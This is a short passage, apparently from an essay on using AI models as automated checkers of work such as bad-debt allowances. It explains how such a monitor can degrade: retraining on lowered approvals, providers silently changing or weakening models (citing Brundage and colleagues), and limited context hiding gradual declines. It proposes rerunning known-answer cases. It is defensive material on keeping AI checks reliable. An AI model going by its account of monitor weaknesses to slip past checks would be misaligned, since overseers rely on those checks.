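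A developer can easily lose this advantage. If it retrains the checker on past approvals, the checker learns the reviewers' lowered standards. If another company runs the checker, that company may change the model. Brundage and colleagues describe providers that updated models during an evaluation, or switched to weaker versions under heavy demand without telling anyone. The developer should keep a set of old cases with known answers and rerun it whenever the checker might have changed.

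A model that sees only the two latest bad-debt allowances may approve every step of a decline, like a new auditor who opens only last year's file. Somebody also has to give the model the original figure.
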